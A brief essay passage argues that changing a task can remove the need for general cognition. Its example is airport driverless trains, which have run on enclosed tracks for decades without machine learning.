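People can also avoid the need for general cognition by changing the task. Many airports have run driverless trains for decades without machine learning, because an enclosed track keeps out nearly everything that can turn up on a road.
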